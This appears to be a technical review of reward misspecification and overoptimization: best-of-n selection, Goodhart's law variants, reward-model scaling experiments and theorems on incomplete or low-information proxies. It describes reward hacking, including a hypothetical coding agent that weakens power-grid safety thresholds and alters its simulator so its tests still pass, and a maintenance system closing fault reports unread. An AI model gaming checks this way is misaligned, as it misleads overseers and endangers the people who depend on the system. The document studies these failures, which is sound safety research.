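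In the two aerospace cases, the conditions that exposed the fault arose for reasons unrelated to it. Engineers chose Ariane 5's trajectory to get the rocket into orbit, and the trajectory happened to take one variable past its limit. MCAS moved the stabilizer by a fixed rule whenever its sensor showed too steep an angle, and it could not search for situations in which the sensor would be wrong.

In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, such a fault does harm when the demand profile happens to land in the failure set. The weather, the customers or the mission determine the profile, regardless of where the program is wrong. Engineers can therefore learn something from failure rates in ordinary use, as long as the use doesn't change.

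An optimizer, which searches for actions with a high score, can affect its own demand profile. Suppose the maintenance system can choose among 1,000 plans, and its score is wrong about only one, which is to close every fault report unread. Picking at random would select that plan one time in a thousand. A system that scores all 1,000 plans and takes the highest-scoring one will select it every time, because it brings the number of open reports to zero. The plans and the error are the same in both cases, and only the method of choosing differs.

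Ordinary traffic might trigger a flaw in a bank's software once in a century, but an attacker looking for flaws might find it within hours and use it every day afterward. The bank's record of trouble-free operation is therefore weak evidence that its software is safe from attack. An optimizer can have a similar effect without hostile intent if the flaw raises its score.

An optimizer steers toward only some of the errors in its score. The score must overstate a plan's value. If it understates the value, the optimizer passes over the plan, and the designers lose whatever that plan would have achieved. The system must also be able to bring about the conditions in which its score is wrong. A program that only predicts which bearing will fail next, and has no influence on the bearings or on how anyone scores its predictions, cannot steer toward its own errors.

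A fault does not have to be in a goal to become more harmful when a system is under more stress or becomes more powerful. A cracked beam can carry a bicycle for years and break under a truck. Littlewood and colleagues mention hardware design faults that leave a system very vulnerable to stresses such as corrosion or electromagnetic interference. The weakness in MCAS became more dangerous when Boeing gave the system more authority.

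The load on a beam, however, does not usually depend on where the crack is, and truck drivers do not seek out cracked bridges. Engineers can post a weight limit and, before the bridge opens, test whether it holds a heavier load.

Some physical forces seem to find the weak spot, as when water under pressure leaks from the worst joint in a pipe. But the water acts only on existing joints, engineers can measure and cap its pressure, and a test at higher pressure will show which joint is weak. The leak also relieves some of the pressure. An optimizer that finds a flaw in its objective gets no comparable relief, because exploiting the flaw raises its score.

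Goal errors would differ less from other design faults if engineers could limit an optimizer's plans as confidently as they limit the pressure in a pipe. Operators who block the maintenance system's access to the reporting software set such a limit, but it rules out only the plan they thought of.

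## Optimization power and how selection enlarges an error in the goal

To study how harm grows as a system compares more plans, researchers first need a way to measure how hard it searches.

### Measuring optimization power

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to one question, a reward model trained to predict human preferences scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 changes neither the language model nor the reward model, so any difference in the result comes from selection alone.

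Researchers usually express the amount of selection as a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original system produces output $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimized system produces it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

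It is zero when the two systems behave identically, and it grows as the optimized system concentrates on outputs the original rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Best-of-n selection has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the original system's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the n answers may be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all rank below it. The divergence is therefore

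$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000.

The formula assumes that the system hardly ever gives the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their example is a system with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large n is, selection can at most produce the better output every time, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The formula is much more accurate for long texts, provided each text is very improbable and n is not too large.

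KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step toward higher reward, produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar result. Some large changes to a system don't affect its reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect it a great deal.

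A broader definition comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, who treat optimization power as the range of policies a system can effectively search. They trained systems on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and varied the systems' power in four ways:

- **Model size.** They enlarged the networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the simulation.
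- **Training steps.** In the Atari game, proxy and true reward rose together at first, but with longer training the true reward fell.
- **Finer control.** When simulated cars could choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- **Better information.** More random testing for infection left the pandemic system's proxy reward about the same and its true reward slightly lower.

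The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In one of the other four, the proxy rewarded the pilot in an Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. More capable systems can therefore do better on the true objective even with a faulty proxy, if the actions that raise the proxy also serve that objective.

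### Three ways a result can worsen

People who say that a goal error gets worse with optimization may mean that the gap between the proxy and true scores widens, that the true score peaks and then declines, or that the true score ends below its starting point. In these invented scores, the proxy rises the same way in all three cases.

| | Before optimization | Moderate optimization | Strong optimization |
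|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| True score, widening gap only | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| True score, peak and decline | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| True score, net loss | 0 | 2 | −5 |

At moderate optimization, the three cases look the same, but they call for different decisions. If the gap is only widening, designers still benefit from optimizing further, though by less than the proxy suggests. If the true score peaks, they should stop near the peak. If the true score would fall below its starting level and they cannot stop in time, they would do better to keep the original system.

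Mathematicians have drawn similar distinctions within Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form, in which overoptimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure becomes steadily less informative but results on the true goal keep improving. These definitions concern optimization without limit, so a true score that peaks early and one that never rises can fall into the same category.

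### Why the gap widens even with well-behaved errors

The gap between proxy and true scores can widen without any flaw for a system to discover. Suppose a proxy scores each option as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the option's true value and $X$ is an error. Let both be independent standard normal variables, which means that they follow the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is then right on average, and its errors have nothing to do with quality.

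An option can score high because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or for both reasons. The true value $V$ and the error $X$ have the same distribution, so they are equally likely to account for a high score. Among options that score $u$, the true value and the error therefore each average $u/2$.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws, the winning option's score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, and half of that is true value.

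| Options compared | KL divergence in nats | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The overestimate triples from the top row to the bottom one, although the proxy is no less accurate. The larger set contains more extreme errors, and selection favors options that have them. The winner's true value also rises, so the top scorer from the largest set is still the best choice, but its expected true value is half its score.

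The true value and the overestimate both grow slowly. Increasing the number of options from 10 to 1,000 adds about 1.2 to the true value, and adding another 1.1 takes a further thousandfold increase, to 1,000,000. For large n, $m_n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ and the divergence is roughly $\ln n$, so the true value and the overestimate both grow about as fast as the square root of the divergence.

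A noisier proxy gives a worse split. Gao and colleagues prove that with independent normal variables, the true value's share of the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error has a standard deviation of 2, this share is one-fifth. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options then has a true value of 1.4 and a score that is 5.8 too high.

Selection also makes the proxy less useful for choosing among the highest-scoring options. When the true value and the error have equal variances, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, in their benign case, this correlation goes to zero as the selection threshold rises, even while the average true value keeps growing.

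### Errors with heavy tails

The steady rise in true value depends on extreme errors being rare. A normal variable that exceeds 4 has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 5, so very high scores usually come from a moderately high true value combined with a moderately large error. With a heavy-tailed error, the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function, so a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error.

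*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that true value and error are independent and that the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's. It proves that, under a mild further condition, the average true value of the options that reach a required score returns to the average for all options as that score rises without limit, because almost all of the selection is for large errors.

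In this example, the true value is still standard normal, but the error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. An error above 4 now has a 55 percent chance of being above 5. The winner's true value averages about 0.8 for n = 10, peaks near 0.9 at around n = 30, and then falls to 0.35 by n = 1,000 and 0.03 by n = 1,000,000. Its proxy score rises from about 14 at n = 1,000 to about 140 at n = 1,000,000.

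These errors have a standard deviation of 1.7, compared with 1 in the earlier example, but the wider spread does not explain the result. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, the winner's true value would still rise with n, reaching 2.4 when n is one million.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of optimization power when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that in this case a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the original policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

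The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic." A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post that grew into the paper, objected that ending up no better than without optimization isn't very bad. Its authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting," the term for a model's loss of one skill while it learns another. They added that if error and true value are independent, selection cannot push the true value below its ordinary average. Under that assumption, heavy tails can make the true value rise and then fall, but they cannot cause a net loss.

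To check whether reward models in actual use have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two such models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and a targeted search for extreme scores found none high enough to cause the effect. However, the search could not cover every possible text, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

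Two years earlier, Gao and colleagues had found that the true score fell. It would keep rising if errors were always light-tailed and independent of quality.

### The 2022 experiments with a gold model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure the true score throughout optimization, which would have required many expensive human judgements. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to stand in for the true objective. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90 percent of those labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

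They then optimized a version of the language model GPT-3 against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the smaller reward model picked "A sponge." With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the smaller model picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for individual questions are erratic, so the rise and fall is clear only in averages over many questions.

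To describe the averages, Gao and colleagues let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting score to zero. The gold score $R$ fits these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the initial rise, and $\beta$ governs how soon the decline begins. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the result of a new experiment up to n = 60,000 well.

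The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and the gain is gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. If the curves held beyond that point, further optimization would produce a net loss, but fitted curves become less trustworthy the further they extend past the data.

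As the proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance.

A larger language model, by contrast, did not make the overoptimization worse. The 6-billion-parameter model started from better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This differs from the simulations by Pan and colleagues, in which larger networks often did more harm. One possible reason is that the larger language model wrote better answers without searching any harder for flaws in the proxy. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, so their result is weak evidence about much larger systems, but it shows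 that model size and optimization power are different.

The experiments also used models from the GPT-3 generation, which is old by the field's standards. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can. Because the experiments used the gold model in place of human judgement, they could not capture errors in human judgement itself.

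### Why the true score can fall

Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, since they let the true score rise forever. A correlation between error and true value is not enough to explain it either, provided the two remain jointly normal. With $c$ for their covariance, Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis gives the true value's share of a high score as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2c}$$

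This share is the same at every high score, so the true value either rises in a straight line with the proxy score or, if $c$ is negative enough, falls from the outset. The true value can rise and then fall only if the errors of high-scoring options differ in some way from those of ordinary options.

Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails. True values are standard normal. The proxy score equals the true value if that value is above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre options in between, the score includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. A score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large positive error, because only about one option in a billion has a true value that high. Strong selection therefore cannot raise the average true value above 1. If the scores of good options had the same large errors,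 the average would rise without limit. Making a proxy more accurate about the best options can therefore leave its users worse off.

Gao and colleagues favor the explanation that optimization pushes a system beyond the kinds of answers on which the proxy was accurate. For example, a proxy that associates length with quality may be accurate for every answer in its training data. Selection then favors answers longer than any of those, and the extra length adds nothing or makes them worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls the same process "optimization amplification," in which search pressure pushes a system toward outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data.

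Kwa and colleagues also think that dependence between error and quality is the most likely reason for the decline in the 2022 experiments, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Readers of their earlier post had argued for this dependence. One observed that smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but would not in a world with far more imitation humans than real ones. Such an error is very unlike random noise, because it appears only after something has changed the world enough to break the old relationship.

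### How much data a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers train a proxy on $M$ pairwise comparisons and allow the optimized system a KL divergence of $K$, the gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

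$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the gain. With plenty of data, allowing more divergence helps. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the data can no longer reliably guide further optimization.

Their theory treats the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only a fraction $p$ of them are suitable answers to any given question. They prove that no method can gain more than

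$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\big(K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

The limit from $K$ matches the square-root growth in best-of-n selection. The limit from $M$ comes from counting the responses in the data. Each comparison involves two responses, so the data cover at most $2M$, and about $2pM$ of those suit the question. The data contain no information about other responses, so the system can at best pick the top one of roughly $2pM$ normal draws, which gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$.

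Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the divergence $K$ grow in step with $\ln(pM)$, where $pM$ is the effective number of comparisons for a question. Doubling the usable $K$ therefore requires roughly squaring $pM$. Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and developers have 100,000 comparisons, so that $pM$ is 1,000 and the usable divergence is about 6.9 nats. To double that to 13.8 nats, they need a $pM$ of 1,000,000, or 100 million comparisons. This thousandfold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent, a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

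Under this rule, each time a developer doubles the room for optimization, the cost is multiplied by a larger factor than the time before. By comparison, an engineer can double the spare capacity in a waterworks by buying twice as many spare pumps.

The constants are less certain than the shape. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve a gain of the predicted form, but with $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\ln(1 + 2pM)$. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, the first expression is 1.5 and the second is 7.6. The two bounds come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ only when there is a very large amount of data.

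The researchers updated the 2022 design. Their gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new questions, with 8,192 candidate answers per question. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all amounts of selection.

This table shows how closely four possible rules fit those peaks for the smallest proxy with error-free labels. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

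| Peak gain grows in proportion to | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for this proxy, and when the researchers added noise to its labels, $\log M$ fit very slightly better. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. Either growth rate implies steeply diminishing returns to data.

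The fits describe how high the peak is, but not how far the true score falls beyond it. The theory doesn't predict a fall, because its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder cannot lower the expected true score. This is not guaranteed for trained reward models. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the best amount of selection for each proxy. Developers who train a system on human preferences have no gold score. To set $K$ by the rule, they would need a value for $p$, which in the theory is only a stylized measure of how well comparisons on one question carry over to another.

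## When optimizing a wrong goal ends worse than doing nothing

If a proxy's errors are unrelated to quality, selecting on it can become useless, but the average result won't be worse than it would have been without the proxy. Pursuing a proxy causes a net loss only if it damages something people value. Two theorems give conditions for this, one concerning what the proxy leaves out and the other how little information it carries.

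### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

Suppose a waterworks has ten work crews. It assigns $a$ of them to repairing leaks and $b$ to testing the water for contamination, so $a + b = 10$. Crews can split their time, so the numbers need not be whole. The true value of an assignment is

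$$\ln a + \ln b$$

Each extra crew on a job adds less than the one before, and no amount of repair makes up for a complete lack of testing. The scheduling system's proxy is $a$ alone.

| Crews on leaks (the proxy) | Crews on testing | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

The waterworks starts with two crews on leaks, which is too few, so the first transfers help. The true value peaks at an even split. It returns to its starting level with eight crews on leaks, and any further transfer leaves the town worse off than if the operators had never used the system. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 1 percent while the true value drops by 4.6.

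Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn from gain to loss using sensitivity, the value an attribute gains per unit of resources put into it. In the waterworks, sensitivity is $1/a$ for leaks and $1/b$ for testing. At the start these are 0.5 and 0.125, so moving a small amount of work from testing to leaks gains more value than it loses. With nine crews on leaks, they are 0.11 and 1, so moving more work to leaks loses more value than it gains. The proxy leaves out this loss because it has no term for testing.

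"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers include only those two in the proxy that the system optimizes. When the researchers simulated this, the true value rose, leveled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting point whichever two attributes they included in the proxy.

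Suppose the site starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and revenue and engagement at 1, a total of 16. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. A system that maximizes revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. This net loss is limited because the budget caps the sum of the squared values, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

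The theory assumes that designers will leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defends this assumption by comparing reward functions with contracts. Contracts are routinely incomplete, mainly because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A contract may also omit terms that would be too costly to enforce, much as a reward function may omit what engineers cannot yet build into it.

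### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They note that this final state is not necessarily bad.

Their main theorem adds two conditions. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of a state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that the available resources allow it. For every level of value $u$, the set

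$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the waterworks, are enough to ensure this under some further technical assumptions. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, fully optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to any chosen level $u$ or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The required distance depends on $u$ and the proxy. The result holds for any optimization algorithm and any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes.

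A minimum staffing rule shows why the second condition matters. If the law requires at least three crews on testing, the scheduling system stops at seven on leaks, and the true value ends at 3.04, up from 2.77. With a minimum of two, the true value ends where it began. With a minimum of one, it ends at 2.20, and with no minimum, the loss has no limit. The proxy is equally wrong in all four cases, and the system optimizes it as far as the rule allows.

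The first condition fails if crews are equally valuable on either job. If the true value were $a + b$, every full assignment would be worth 10, and the omission would do no harm. If it were $2a + b$, moving every crew to leaks would raise the value from 12 to 20. If it were $a + 2b$, the same move would lower the value from 18 to 10. So when the first condition fails, some incomplete proxies avoid the guaranteed loss, but others may still do harm.

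Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two changes to the model that can prevent the loss. One is to hold every omitted attribute fixed. If two crews work on leaks, five work on testing and three are idle, a system that must leave testing alone can still put the idle crews on leaks, which raises the true value from 2.30 to 3.22. If all ten crews are busy, it has none to add. Designers would also have to protect attributes they never listed, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult.

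The other change is to let people replace the proxy as circumstances change. At the waterworks, operators could use $a$ as the proxy until the split is even, then stop. In general, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. The researchers prove that this improves outcomes if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If the robot can waste resources, it might ruin water testing for a negligible gain in repairs, and only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss. People must also remain able to change the proxy, which research on corrigibility tries to ensure.

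### Proxies that leave nothing out

Listing every attribute people value would not solve the problem if the proxy weighed them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with missing attributes. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that increase with everything people value but trade one attribute against another at different rates than people would.

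In the waterworks, suppose the proxy is $0.6 \ln a + 0.4 \ln b$. The system puts six crews on leaks, for a true value of 3.18, close to the best possible 3.22. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it puts nine crews on leaks and the true value drops to 2.20. In this family of proxies, a small mistake in the weights lowers the true value only slightly, even under unlimited optimization.

A proxy of $1.01a + b$ counts both jobs almost equally, but maximizing it sends every crew to leaks, because a crew always adds slightly more to the score there. The proxy is wrong because it makes the two jobs interchangeable, although each has diminishing returns.

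Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic at a chosen level if every possible optimizer, given unlimited power, ends with an average true value at or below that level. When the possible amounts of each attribute are bounded, such a proxy exists if and only if some efficient state has a true value that low. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Every full assignment at the waterworks is efficient, including those with almost no testing.

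They also ask how closely a proxy must match the true objective to rule out catastrophe. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. If a proxy matches the first three ratings but gives the collision a 1, a strong optimizer will choose the collision. Twenty switches would have over a million settings, and a single wrong rating could have the same effect.

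The result is less severe when people regard many states as perfect. If they give 200 of 1,000 states the highest possible rating and use at least three different ratings, a proxy must be wrong about at least 201 states to guarantee that every optimizer ends in the worst one. With a single wrong rating, the worst state can at most tie with the perfect ones, so an optimizer might choose any of them.

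Both examples involve a large error in at least one state. If a proxy is never wrong by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ in any state, unlimited optimization loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. Suppose the best state is worth 0.90 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. That state's proxy score is at least 0.85, so the highest-scoring state also scores at least 0.85, and its true value is at least 0.80. This would be a form of graceful failure, since the loss stays in proportion to the error. But designers can seldom check every state, and a sample is likely to miss a single bad score among a million.

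Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how little disagreement the designers allow on sampled states. They prove this by adding a very thin spike to the proxy at the worst state. They call this construction unnatural and stress that it shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require an assumption about which proxies training favors. An obvious assumption is that it favors simple ones, but changing the formal definition of simplicity can make the estimate as high or as low as one likes.

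### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable system can optimize it safely. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Such an objective could reward a cure for cancer without specifying how to find it, but it also wouldn't directly limit the methods used.

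In one example, a coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. Its proxy goal is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, and the risk of a severe blackout rises.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. One is $V_0$, the best average true value that an uninformed policy can achieve, where "uninformed" means chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For the grid, $V_0$ is the value of leaving people to run it as they do now. Random actions would rarely do much harm, because an agent needs considerable skill even to get a code change accepted.

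In the other baseline, the agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function that has nothing to do with people's preferences. The best average true value from this is $\bar V$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be far below $V_0$, because a capable agent with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something people would hate.

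Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, $V^\dagger$, which can lie anywhere from $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$. A "catastrophic" result may therefore be a disaster or only slightly worse than leaving the agent switched off, depending on the threshold.

The last ingredient is attainability. If $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$ in the actual environment, then the attainability of $o$ is the highest probability any policy can give it:

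$$\alpha^*(o) = \sup_\pi \rho^*(o \mid \pi)$$

Designers write the proxy before they know which environment the agent will face, so the theorem uses the average of $\alpha^*(o)$ over possible environments, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$. With $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the proxy, Marklund and colleagues prove that performance can reach the threshold only if

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

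The left side is the mutual information, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. A fixed-length message describing the designer's preferences must have at least that many bits. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ describes a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The KL term on the right grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The fraction in front of it is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify, since the agent may be unable to reach a given one.

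The researchers explain this with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0. Each outcome has the same small chance of being safe, independently of the others. If each also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, we can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, of which the agent can reach only one. The designer doesn't know which one. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so to get a safe result half the time, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in about half the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the information the proxy needs adds up across groups.

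With a safe result required half the time, so that $V^\dagger = 0.5$, the formula for this case gives the following minimums:

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits |
| 1 in $2^{1000}$ | 1 in a million | 500 million bits |

A person choosing the better of two answers supplies at most one bit of information, so the second row would take at least four million choices. The third row is about 62 megabytes, which is small for a computer file but would take far more choices to supply.

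Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They define an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out any safe outcome, not to write out a particular one. If one record in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about ten bits, however long the records were. Their estimate therefore depends on safe records being extraordinarily rare, which they assume but do not measure.

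### Why some optimization can still help

When the designer cannot supply enough information for unlimited optimization, a limited amount may still be useful. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They let the agent choose a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ picks at random among the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of optimization. At $\lambda = 0$ the proxy has no influence, and the average true value is $V_0$. They prove that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget does better than $V_0$ at some positive $\lambda$. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

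Their proof uses the proxy $\hat r = \eta r^* + \text{noise}$, where a small $\eta$ keeps the information within budget. Even this weak signal makes the agent more likely to choose better policies. At first, the true value rises with $\lambda$ at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the policies. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the standard deviation is also 0.1, the gain is only 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$.

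When the conditions of both results hold, moderate optimization can beat both extremes, as it does in the waterworks when the system stops after assigning between two and eight crews to leaks. But the proof doesn't give designers the right value of $\lambda$ or guarantee more than a tiny gain. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are random noise, and a proxy that consistently rewards the wrong thing may do harm from the first step.

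### How far the assumptions hold

The information theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that people dislike a blackout on Monday would tell us nothing about whether they dislike one on Tuesday. Real preferences have patterns, and training on human feedback works only because of them.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem by sorting outcomes into known categories. People value all outcomes in a category equally, but the values of different categories are independent. The fraction in the formula then depends on how often the agent can reach a category, rather than how often it can reach a single outcome, and this can greatly change the result.

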